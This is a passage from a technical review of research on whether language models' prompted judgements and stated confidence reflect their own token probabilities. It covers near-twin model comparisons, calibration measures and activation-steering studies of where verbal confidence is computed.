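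Their result still guides researchers' choice of method. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites it as a reason to use token probabilities instead of prompted judgements. But the ranking of the prompts may not hold generally. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar set of prompts to study the inferences people draw from words like "some", which often suggests "not all". In that study, prompted judgements were generally more accurate than direct probabilities, and none of the three prompts was consistently best.

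### The near-twin test

Answering accurately doesn't establish that a model is reporting its own probabilities, because it might have learned from textbooks that "keys" takes "are". Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore looked for privileged access, in the sense defined in their temperature experiment with Lederman.

The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. They computed ΔDirect and ΔMeta for every model on every item. Then, for every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they calculated the correlation across items between A's ΔMeta and B's ΔDirect. If A has privileged access, its prompted answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

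But A's answers could fit its own probabilities better than B's even if A had no special access to them. Models trained on similar data make similar predictions, so A's answers will tend to fit a similar model's probabilities better than an unrelated model's, and no model is more similar to A than A itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore tested whether A's answers fit its own probabilities better than its similarity to B would predict.

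They measured the similarity between models A and B in two ways. The first ranked pairs by kinship, from closest to most distant: the same model, versions trained with a different random seed, base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. The second was the correlation between A's ΔDirect and B's ΔDirect, which can be calculated without knowing how the models were built. They used both measures in a regression to predict how well A's answers match B's probabilities, and checked whether the match was unusually good when A and B were the same model.

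The most similar models in the study are OLMo models that differ only in the random seed. They share an architecture, a vocabulary and a training recipe, and they saw the same training data in a different order. If one model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the other model's, the advantage would have to come from its particular weights. A comparison between less similar models, such as Llama and Qwen, can't rule out differences in architecture, vocabulary or training recipe as the cause.

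### Accurate answers, weak agreement

Song, Hu and Mahowald began their grammar experiment with 1,048 sentence pairs, 670 from BLiMP (a standard collection of such pairs) and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Their main analysis used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a pair that every model gets right can't show which model's probabilities an answer follows. They used eight prompts for each pair, five about whether a sentence was good, grammatical or acceptable and three about which sentence the model would produce.

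All the models beat chance with both methods. Those below 70 billion parameters were more accurate with direct probabilities, and the larger ones were more accurate when prompted. But the two methods often disagreed about individual items. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.25. For example, if each method picked the grammatical sentence 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of items. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this to 86.5%, a quarter of the way from 82% to perfect agreement.

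The correlation between a model's ΔMeta and its own ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25 on the contested pairs, so one measurement accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the other. Using contested pairs probably lowers the correlation, because it removes the easy items on which the measurements agree. Even so, how strongly a model prefers a sentence when asked is a poor predictor of how much more probable it finds that sentence.

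A second experiment tested word prediction, which is closer to what the models learned to do. It used four sets of 1,000 items, each with a sentence opening and two possible last words of similar frequency. One set came from Wikipedia and another from news articles published in late October 2024, after most of the models' training data ended. In a typical news item, the opening says that some cosmetics use olive oil "as their", and the two possible last words are "base" and "untrained". For the third set, Song, Hu and Mahowald replaced every word in the news sentences with another of the same part of speech, producing nonsense with roughly normal syntax. The fourth set contained randomly chosen words.

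The last two sets are useful because they have no right answer. On ordinary text, a model's answers and its probabilities both track the correct word, so every model's answers resemble every other model's probabilities. Nonsense gives models much less common knowledge to rely on, so a model with access to its own preferences would have more chance to give answers that match its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities. When asked, the models nearly always chose the original word on ordinary text and showed little preference between the options on nonsense.

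The near-twin comparison gave the same result in every case. The first column of numbers below shows the average correlation between one OLMo model's prompted answers and another OLMo model's probabilities. The second shows how much the correlation changes when the probabilities come from the same model as the answers.

| Items | Another OLMo model | Change for the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Contested grammar pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
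| All grammar pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Across all 21 models, a model's prompted answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar models, so the answers weren't random. But with similarity controlled for, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected, and slightly worse relative to unrelated models. Models with at least 70 billion parameters, analyzed separately, also showed no advantage in matching their own probabilities over those of other models.

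### What the null result can't exclude

The test is strict because the twins are so similar, but their similarity also makes a real effect hard to detect. Suppose A's answers are a noisy reading of its own probabilities and correlate with them at 0.36. If the noise is unrelated to B, A's answers will correlate with B's probabilities at 0.36 multiplied by the correlation between the two models' probabilities. If that correlation is 0.98, the result is 0.353. A's advantage would then be only 0.007, about the size of the insignificant differences in the table.

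The regression across all the models has a related weakness. If model A's answers were a noisy reading of its own probabilities, they would match other models' probabilities in proportion to how similar those models are to A. Controlling for similarity could then remove the advantage the test is meant to detect. The existing results therefore do not rule out a weak reading of a model's own probabilities, though a strong one would have produced much higher correlations. A sharper test would use only items on which the twins' own probabilities disagree, and check which twin's probabilities each model's answers follow.

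The strictest comparison used near-twin models with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so they had little training in answering questions. Song, Hu and Mahowald acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. Their prompts also called for an immediate answer, so the models could not reason or try out a continuation before choosing.

Some later studies find that models predict themselves better than other models predict them. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models on several tasks, such as predicting a word of their own future reply, and found a self-advantage without special training (p = 0.021). But they compared each model with an average of the others and didn't control for how similar the models were. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Qwen 3 models' explanations of their own answers helped predict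 their behaviour 3 percentage points better than other models' explanations did. The researchers deliberately excluded models from the same family from that comparison, but a near-twin test would need those models.

Training may help models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, but the evidence is mixed. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports this advantage in models trained on self-prediction, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a different model trained on the same data did just as well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that a model may predict itself better because its predictions and behaviour rely on the same learned concepts, even if it has no mechanism for observing its own processing. Singh and colleagues similarly note that a model uses its hidden states to classify the sentiment of a review, and nobody takes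 this as evidence that it is observing those states.

### Prompting as an added task

One reply to results like Hu and Levy's is that a prompted question tests not only the model's knowledge but also its ability to understand the question, apply it to the sentence and answer in the right format. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares this with research on young children, who can fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't keep all the information in mind.

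If that is the explanation, the gap between direct and prompted results should shrink as models become more capable. Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the gap shrank with size for both word prediction and grammar. They also tested one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at ten stages of training. Its direct word predictions soon levelled off, while its prompted ones kept improving. The model apparently learned to predict the words before it learned to answer questions about them.

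This explains why small models do badly when prompted, but not why Song, Hu and Mahowald's largest models, which were more accurate when prompted, showed no same-model advantage. A model can get better at the added task by learning more about grammar, without getting better at reporting its probabilities.

Experiments on 2026 models support the same distinction. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared the two methods on agreement errors in 101 languages. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the direct method's lead over prompting fell from 22.8 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 3.8 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. These are the versions with post-training. In the largest Gemma 4, averaged over all the languages, prompting was ahead:

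| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Direct accuracy | Prompted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| After post-training | 76.1% | 82.3% |

Prompting became the more accurate method because post-training lowered direct accuracy by over 9 points and prompted accuracy by only 2. If the prompted answers simply reported the probabilities, both should have fallen by similar amounts. However, Chen and Jumelet measured the post-trained model's probabilities inside its chat format and the base model's on plain text, so the change in format may have affected the comparison.

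Chen and Jumelet point out that they were measuring a gap in knowledge, not testing for privileged access. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two methods agree on individual items. The largest Qwen 3.5 model they tested scored 82.4% when measured directly and 80.5% when prompted, so the two methods could agree on anywhere from 63% to 98% of items.

### When a correct judgement is a wrong self-report

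Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested models on sentences whose meaning or suitability depends on which word is stressed. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both are grammatical, so a model has to use the context to choose. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight common ways, including capitals, bold and italics. The 17 instruction-tuned models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

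Comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences was more accurate than chance for every model, and more accurate than prompting for small models. But for some of the larger models, asking which sentence was better was much more accurate than comparing probabilities. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached 95.3% accuracy with one such prompt. Yes-or-no questions about single sentences worked less well.

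Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce stress marking unprompted, so both sentences are improbable whichever word is stressed, which makes comparing their probabilities noisier. This matters less when both sentences are already in the question. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers around the stressed word with random strings of symbols such as "$:#". Direct probabilities still beat chance in every model, but their accuracy fell further than that of the two-sentence prompts, even allowing for their different starting points. The number of cases in which these prompts significantly outperformed probabilities rose from five to twelve.

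Pasternak therefore treats the two methods as complementary. Prompting tests something like comprehension, and measuring probabilities tests something like production. Pasternak notes that Song, Hu and Mahowald rely on null results to conclude that prompted judgements aren't introspective. Even if they are right, the judgements could still reveal knowledge of language.

That is a good defence of prompting as a test of language, but it makes prompting less suitable as a source of self-reports. Where the two methods disagree, a model can correctly judge one sentence to be better while giving the other a higher probability. The same answer would be wrong if the model had been asked which sentence it was more likely to produce. Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models that question in their production prompts, and agreement with the probabilities was low there too.

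Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, found evidence that could help explain the divergence. They trained a linear classifier on six base models' hidden states for ordinary sentences and for copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On established English grammar tests, the classifier separated good sentences from bad ones better than the models' string probabilities did. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately (0.09 to 0.47) with those probabilities.

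A linear model could also predict a sentence's average log-probability per token from the hidden state at its last token, explaining 51% to 68% of the variation. The hidden state therefore contains information about both whether the sentence is grammatical and how probable it was. Wang and colleagues didn't test which of these a prompted answer uses, but a model that relied on the information about grammaticality would give accurate judgements that track its probabilities poorly.

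## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

A model's *stated confidence* is the number or phrase it writes when someone asks how sure it is of an answer. Researchers who can see the log-probabilities can also compute a *token confidence* from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that token confidence is available for anything a model writes, while stated confidence is available only if someone asks for it.

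If a model could read its own token probabilities, one might expect its stated confidence to match them. This is hard to test because the several ways of computing token confidence give different results.

### Three formulas for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Burkina Faso and it answers "Ouagadougou", which it generates as three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98.

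The simplest measure is the probability of the first token. It suits multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both the raw probability and its share of the total for all the answer letters. If B has a probability of 0.60 and the other letters have 0.20 between them, B's share is 0.75. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other tokens, such as spaces or the opening word of a sentence.

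A second measure is the probability of the whole sequence:

`p_1 × p_2 × p_3 = 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.53`

To compare answers of different lengths, many researchers use a length-normalised version, the geometric mean:

`(p_1 × p_2 × p_3)^(1/3) = 0.81`

The same answer therefore has a token confidence of 0.60, 0.53 or 0.81. Length normalisation can also understate uncertainty, because near-certain tokens raise the mean. If the first token has a probability of 0.60 and all the others are certain, the geometric mean is 0.84 for a three-token answer and 0.95 for a ten-token answer, although the uncertainty is the same in both.

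None of these numbers is the probability that the answer is right. As in the coin-toss example, some of the model's probability may go to other wordings of the same answer, such as "The capital is Ouagadougou".

P(True) is a hybrid of stated confidence and token probability. As *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) explains, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". Like stated confidence, P(True) is a judgement in response to a question, but the researcher reads it before the sampler draws a token.

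### Early disagreement

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used P(True). It found that models were more confident in correct answers but assessed themselves imperfectly, according to the summary in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that the stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than their conditional probabilities, often with half the calibration error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement among several sampled answers worked better than stated confidence, though no method was consistently best.

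These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers compared stated confidence with different things. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they estimated the probability of each answer from ten samples. Like token probabilities, agreement among samples can be high for a wrong answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found it a poor substitute for stated confidence in two models, because separate samples often repeated the same error.

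### The same answers with a different winner

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much the measuring procedure matters. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They used four question sets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 answers each.

They then varied the text that preceded each answer when computing its length-normalised token confidence, but kept the answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong the same. One version used the prompt that had produced the answer, and another used only the question followed by "Answer:".

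| Signal, averaged over 20 combinations | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Measured by AUROC, stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the difference was statistically clear both times.

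The calibration errors for token confidence under the two prompts are similar only because they are averages. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question, which was mostly too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was mostly too high. Low confidence gives a smaller calibration error when a model is usually wrong, and high confidence does when it is usually right. In individual combinations, the gap in calibration error between stated and token confidence changed by 0.287 on average between prompts, nearly as much as the original gap of 0.304. In 8 combinations, the prompt also changed which of the two had the lower calibration error.

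Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability barely affected how token confidence ranked the answers. The instruction likely mattered because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word reply improbable even when the model can answer correctly. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since both prompts specified a single-letter answer and the confidence measure with the highest AUROC never changed.

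The effect also appeared in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but was weaker in models without post-training. A claim about whether a model's stated confidence matches "its probability" is therefore incomplete without the exact prompt.

Stated confidence can also vary with how an answer is worded and which model produced it. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, the models gave the standard form of a correct trivia answer a probability 0.114 higher than an accepted alternative form. That gap is about twice the 0.056 difference between correct answers and plausible wrong ones across all the datasets. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave slightly more confidence to its own wrong answer than to another model's, although nothing in the prompt identified the source.

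When the prompt does identify the source, the preference can be much larger. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the same answers placed in the user's turn and in the model's. The model gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when they were in the user's turn, but up to 60% when they were in its own.

### What stated confidence predicts

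In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) recorded stated confidence and token probabilities for the same multiple-choice answers from four models that answered without reasoning first. In a later step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know".

Token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 across models and datasets, compared with 0.51 to 0.68. But stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token confidence predicted both about equally well.

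Kumaran then used regression to remove the part of stated confidence explained by token confidence. The remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). In the reverse test, the part of token confidence not explained by stated confidence still predicted correctness (median 0.69). Stated confidence was still linked to the decision after controlling for the difficulty of each question.

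Kumaran concludes that stated confidence expresses how ready a model is to commit to an answer. The pattern could also arise if the model persistently misjudged certain answers, and this affected both its stated confidence and its decision. Either way, stated confidence contains something stable that token confidence lacks, which would be odd if the model were just reporting its token probabilities.

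The comparison is less informative for models that reason before they answer. The reasoning may make one answer almost certain before the model writes it, so the probability of the answer token does not reflect any earlier doubt. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token confidence did in four of the seven cases where both were available.

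### Why the numbers cluster

Models use few of the available values when they state their confidence on a 0–100 scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 gave its confidence as 95 in 42.1% of replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies.

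These common values are also too high. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it stated a confidence of 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it stated 100. Stated confidence still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88.

Smaller models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Scale doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age. Their stated confidence predicted which model had written a reply better than it predicted whether the reply was right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, and it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5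 and GPT-4o. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate of 15 frontier models was not the best calibrated.

The clustering probably occurs partly because a model writes its confidence the same way it writes any other text. People write "95% sure" far more often than "93% sure", so a model trained on their writing will tend to favour 95 when stating its confidence. Dai and Wang's other experiments support this explanation. When they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' answers still clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range. The preference for round numbers also persisted on unusual scales such as 0–73.

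Stated confidence became more informative on a coarser scale. Dai and Wang measured how much of the information behind a model's answers was captured by its stated confidence, expressed as a ratio where 1 means all of it. Moving from a 0–100 to a 0–20 scale raised this ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If stated confidence were read from a finely graded internal value, a coarser scale should lose information.

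### The probabilities behind the written number

The sampler draws the digits of a confidence statement from next-token distributions, and the reader sees only the digits drawn. Suppose that a model is about to write a tens digit and gives 9 a probability of 0.60, 8 a probability of 0.30 and 7 a probability of 0.10. For the units digit, it gives 5 a probability of 0.80 and 0 a probability of 0.20. At a temperature of zero it writes "95". It would also write "95" if the 9 had a probability of 0.98 and the 8 had 0.02. The written number hides the difference between these two cases, but an average over the digits preserves it:

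`confidence = sum_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + sum_d d × P(units digit = d)`

This gives 89 in the first case and about 94 in the second.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested this formula on four text-classification datasets. The formula is approximate because the distribution for the units digit depends on the tens digit, and a standard interface returns that distribution only for the tens digit that was sampled. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simpler, single-digit version. The model's confidence begins with "0.", and the formula averages over the ten digits that could come next.

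Merdjanovska and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of scoring stated confidence. The test discards a model's least confident answers, measures the accuracy of the rest, and repeats this for every possible cut-off. The score is the area under the resulting curve. But on one dataset Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values, and gave more than half of its answers exactly 95%, so there were very few possible cut-offs. One cut-off discarded 23.6% of the answers and left an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next discarded 39.7%.

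Many researchers had joined such points with straight lines, which credits a method with cut-offs it can't provide. Drawing the curve in steps avoids this. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
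| Token confidence | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over digits | – | 0.736 | 0.670 |

Under stepwise scoring, agreement among samples fell from first place to last, and stated confidence fell from above token confidence to just below it. But stated confidence still had a higher AUROC than token confidence. The score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated confidence fell by a similar amount, from 0.801 to 0.771, but the interface returned no log-probabilities for a comparison.

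Averaging over the digits gave Qwen3-32B the best stepwise score. It increased the number of distinct confidence values per dataset from 8–12 to at least 630, and reaching 98% accuracy on the dataset above required discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. It also did about as well as averaging the confidence stated in four separate samples, with a quarter of the computation.

Sampling a single number therefore loses some useful information. But AUROC rose by only 0.009, and calibration error fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. Most of the weakness of stated confidence must already be present in the distribution over digits before sampling.

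Letting Qwen3-32B reason first did not remove the clustering, but it made token confidence less predictive, as Kumaran's results would suggest. The AUROC of token confidence fell to 0.529, close to chance, while that of stated confidence was 0.659.

### Revising probabilities in response to evidence

Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, compared the signals in a different way. They asked models to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, showed them evidence, and asked for revised probabilities. They summarised each revision with a coefficient α:

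`log(revised) = α × (log(initial) + log(evidence)) + constant`

When α is 1, the model multiplies its initial probabilities by the weight of the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. A larger α makes the revised probabilities more extreme, and a smaller one makes them more even.

As a check, Farmer and colleagues repeated the analysis with token probabilities instead of stated probabilities. For Llama-3.3-70B, on 191 graduate-level science questions, the two methods showed similar trends, although the token probabilities varied more. For GPT-5.2, on only 30 questions, the median α was about 1.06 for stated probabilities and 0.80 for token probabilities. If two answers start out equally likely and the evidence favours one by four to one, Bayes' rule gives that answer 80%, an α of 1.06 gives it 81%, and an α of 0.80 gives it 75%.

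Thirty questions are too few to say much about the difference. The test also measures how probabilities change, so it doesn't show whether either set is calibrated or whether the two sets agree. A model could revise both kinds of probability in the same way after starting from different values.

### Agreement without self-knowledge

Kumaran found that stated confidence and token confidence are partly correlated, but this could happen without either one influencing the other. Hard questions tend to produce spread-out token probabilities. A model can also recognise a hard question from its wording, as a reader can, and state lower confidence. If each measure correlated at 0.6 with difficulty and the two were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate at 0.36 with each other.

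A model's uncertainty can reflect how difficult a problem is for other models too, which has little to do with the model's knowledge of itself. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave 1,000 mathematics problems to eight models and compared one model's uncertainty with how often the others failed. The other models' error rate had a correlation of about 0.54 with how much the model's answer changed when a problem was reworded, and about 0.25 with the average entropy of its tokens. On problems that the model itself had solved, both correlations remained positive, though the one for entropy was only about 0.14.

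Comparing a model with an outside observer is more informative about self-knowledge, and the evidence from this comparison is unfavourable to it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were each fine-tuned to predict whether Llama's answers were correct, Qwen did better. Qwen's greater ability mattered more than any access Llama had to its own states.

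Stated confidence and token probability measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge. A model could correctly report 99% confidence in the answer "Ouagadougou" even if the probability of writing that exact string was 0.53. It could also give a popular misconception a high token probability and, when asked, correctly say that the misconception is probably false. Clustering in stated confidence can also hide a real connection, because a model may report 95% for many different internal values.

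Testing whether a model uses its token probabilities when it states its confidence requires changing those probabilities while keeping the question equally hard. Kim and Kang used prompts to change the token probabilities of fixed answers, but they deliberately kept the stated confidence fixed too. Even if they had asked for it again after each prompt, any change could have come from the new wording. Intervening on the network's internal states avoids that problem. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions encoding accuracy and stated confidence are almost at right angles, which suggests that the network represents the two separately.

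## Where in the network a stated confidence is computed

Researchers can change an open-weight model's internal vectors while keeping the question and answer fixed, and see whether its stated confidence changes. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to answer two questions. The first was whether a model computes its confidence only when asked for it, or assesses its answer earlier and stores the result. The second was whether the confidence is a readout of the answer's token log-probabilities or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

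A model that stored its log-probabilities and read them back when asked would give a true report of its token probabilities. If the model instead evaluated its answer separately, the result could be accurate about the answer without describing those probabilities.

### An assessment made before the request

The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model answered each question, and Kumaran and colleagues then pasted the question and answer into a new prompt. The prompt continued with a newline, instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and then the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model's next token gave the rating.

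Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at the newline after the answer can't depend on the rating instructions that follow. If changing that vector changes the rating, the model must have assessed the answer before it processed those instructions.

The first method was steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's own vector at one position in one layer. The chosen vector was the network's average vector for 25 answers with very high ratings minus its average for 25 answers with very low ratings. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding this vector at the newline raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in later layers (30 to 35). It had no effect at the token right after the newline.

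Steering shows that the newline can influence the rating, but not how much information it normally holds. Patching measures this by damaging part of the computation and then restoring one piece. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages over other answers made the model give the lowest rating. Restoring the original vector at the newline, in layer 25 alone, brought back 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token's vector brought back none.

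Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline vectors between questions to test whether the newline holds an assessment of the answer or just the answer's content. A vector from a low-confidence trial lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence answer, and a vector from a high-confidence trial raised the rating of a low-confidence one. These shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swapping vectors between trials with similar confidence.

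Finally, they traced how information moves between positions by blocking attention from one position to another. They did this with the full prompt and with a minimal one that had few tokens between the newline and the final colon and required a digit from 0 to 9 as the answer.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Colon reading an irrelevant token (control) | about 10% |
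| Minimal | Colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Minimal | Colon reading the newline | about 21% |
| Minimal | Newline reading the answer | about 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50% |
| Full | The same, except that the newline can still read it | 20% |

With the minimal prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did, so the model does not assess the answer afresh at the colon. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed about 11 percentage points more ratings than the control. The order of the layers also fits an assessment stored at the newline, because attention from the newline to the answer is needed in layers 22 to 28, and attention from the colon to the newline is needed in layers 30 to 36.

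With the full prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, probably because the information can still reach the colon through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them. The last two rows of the table suggest that the newline carries much, but not all, of what the model needs from the final answer token. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call storage the dominant mechanism rather than the only one.

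### How general the result is

The newline also mattered when Gemma rated its answers from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The order of events was the same in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect.

Results were more mixed for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping worked at the newline, but replacing the newline's vector with an average did not disrupt the rating, although it had in Gemma. Information about confidence built up through Magistral's written reasoning and peaked at its last token, so the model probably had other copies to use. In addition, about 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence answers to study.

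Strictly, these experiments show a model assessing an answer while reading it, not while writing it. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the same preceding text produces the same vectors. That would be right if the text were the same, but the rating prompt differed from the prompt that had produced the answer. The rating prompt also began by introducing an answer that the model had previously given, which may have led the model to assess the answer even before it read the rating instructions.

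A companion study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), makes the second concern less serious. Its prompt started directly with the question and asked for a check only after the answer, yet the newline still held information about the model's later verdict. Neither study tested how small changes in wording or an instruction to sound uncertain affect the stored assessment.

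### Weak links to token probability

To find out what the stored assessment contains, Kumaran and colleagues summarized the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together these measures explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The vector at the newline explained a further 38%.

Inconsistent ratings can't account for much of this gap. Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two prompts correlated at 0.63. If both ratings are noisy measures of one underlying confidence, the six measures would still explain only about 16% of the variation in that confidence.

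The 38% figure is harder to interpret. It comes from layer 40, where the prediction was best, but blocking the colon from attending to the newline had the most effect in layers 30 to 36. Some of the information at the newline by layer 40 may therefore arrive too late to affect the rating. Confidence could also be predicted from vectors at positions where steering had no effect, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the model uses the information.

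The position just before the answer is a more direct test, because its final vector produces the logits for the answer's first token. If stated confidence were a readout of those logits, or of the computation leading up to them, interfering at this position should change the rating. Steering, patching and averaging there had no effect. Averaging the vector in a middle layer would normally change the probabilities the network later computes from it, so the ratings apparently didn't depend on those probabilities. Steering at the first answer token, which helps produce the logits for the second, also had no effect.

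This fits the limits of the key-value cache, which doesn't keep the final vector at any position. But the cache does keep traces of earlier steps in the computation, which the model could have used. In a separate analysis, the vector before the answer predicted about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, while the vector at the newline predicted about 75%. So some relevant information was available before the answer, but the model seems to have relied on an assessment it made afterwards.

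The six measures also describe only the exact wording of an answer and miss the probability the model gave to other wordings of it. A stated confidence that followed the model's distribution over answers could therefore match them poorly. The results are evidence against stated confidence being a readout of the answer's token log-probabilities, but they don't show whether it reflects how often the model would give the same answer.

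### Catching errors

If the stored assessment is an evaluation of the answer, it should also help a model detect its mistakes. In their error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked it to reply Y or N to whether each was correct. Gemma replied Y for 98% of its correct answers, but also for 68% of its wrong ones.

Among the wrong answers, log-probability barely distinguished the errors Gemma caught from those it missed (AUROC 0.53). Stated confidence did better, at 0.70, and a linear classifier reading the newline vector in layer 30 reached 0.96. The classifier predicts Gemma's verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is right. Gemma's verdict was largely fixed by the newline, even when it was wrong.

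Patching gave a result similar to that of the confidence experiments. After the researchers damaged the answer tokens, restoring the newline vector recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But replacing only the newline vector with an average had no effect unless they also disrupted the last answer token, which suggests that the two positions hold overlapping copies of Gemma's assessment of its answer.

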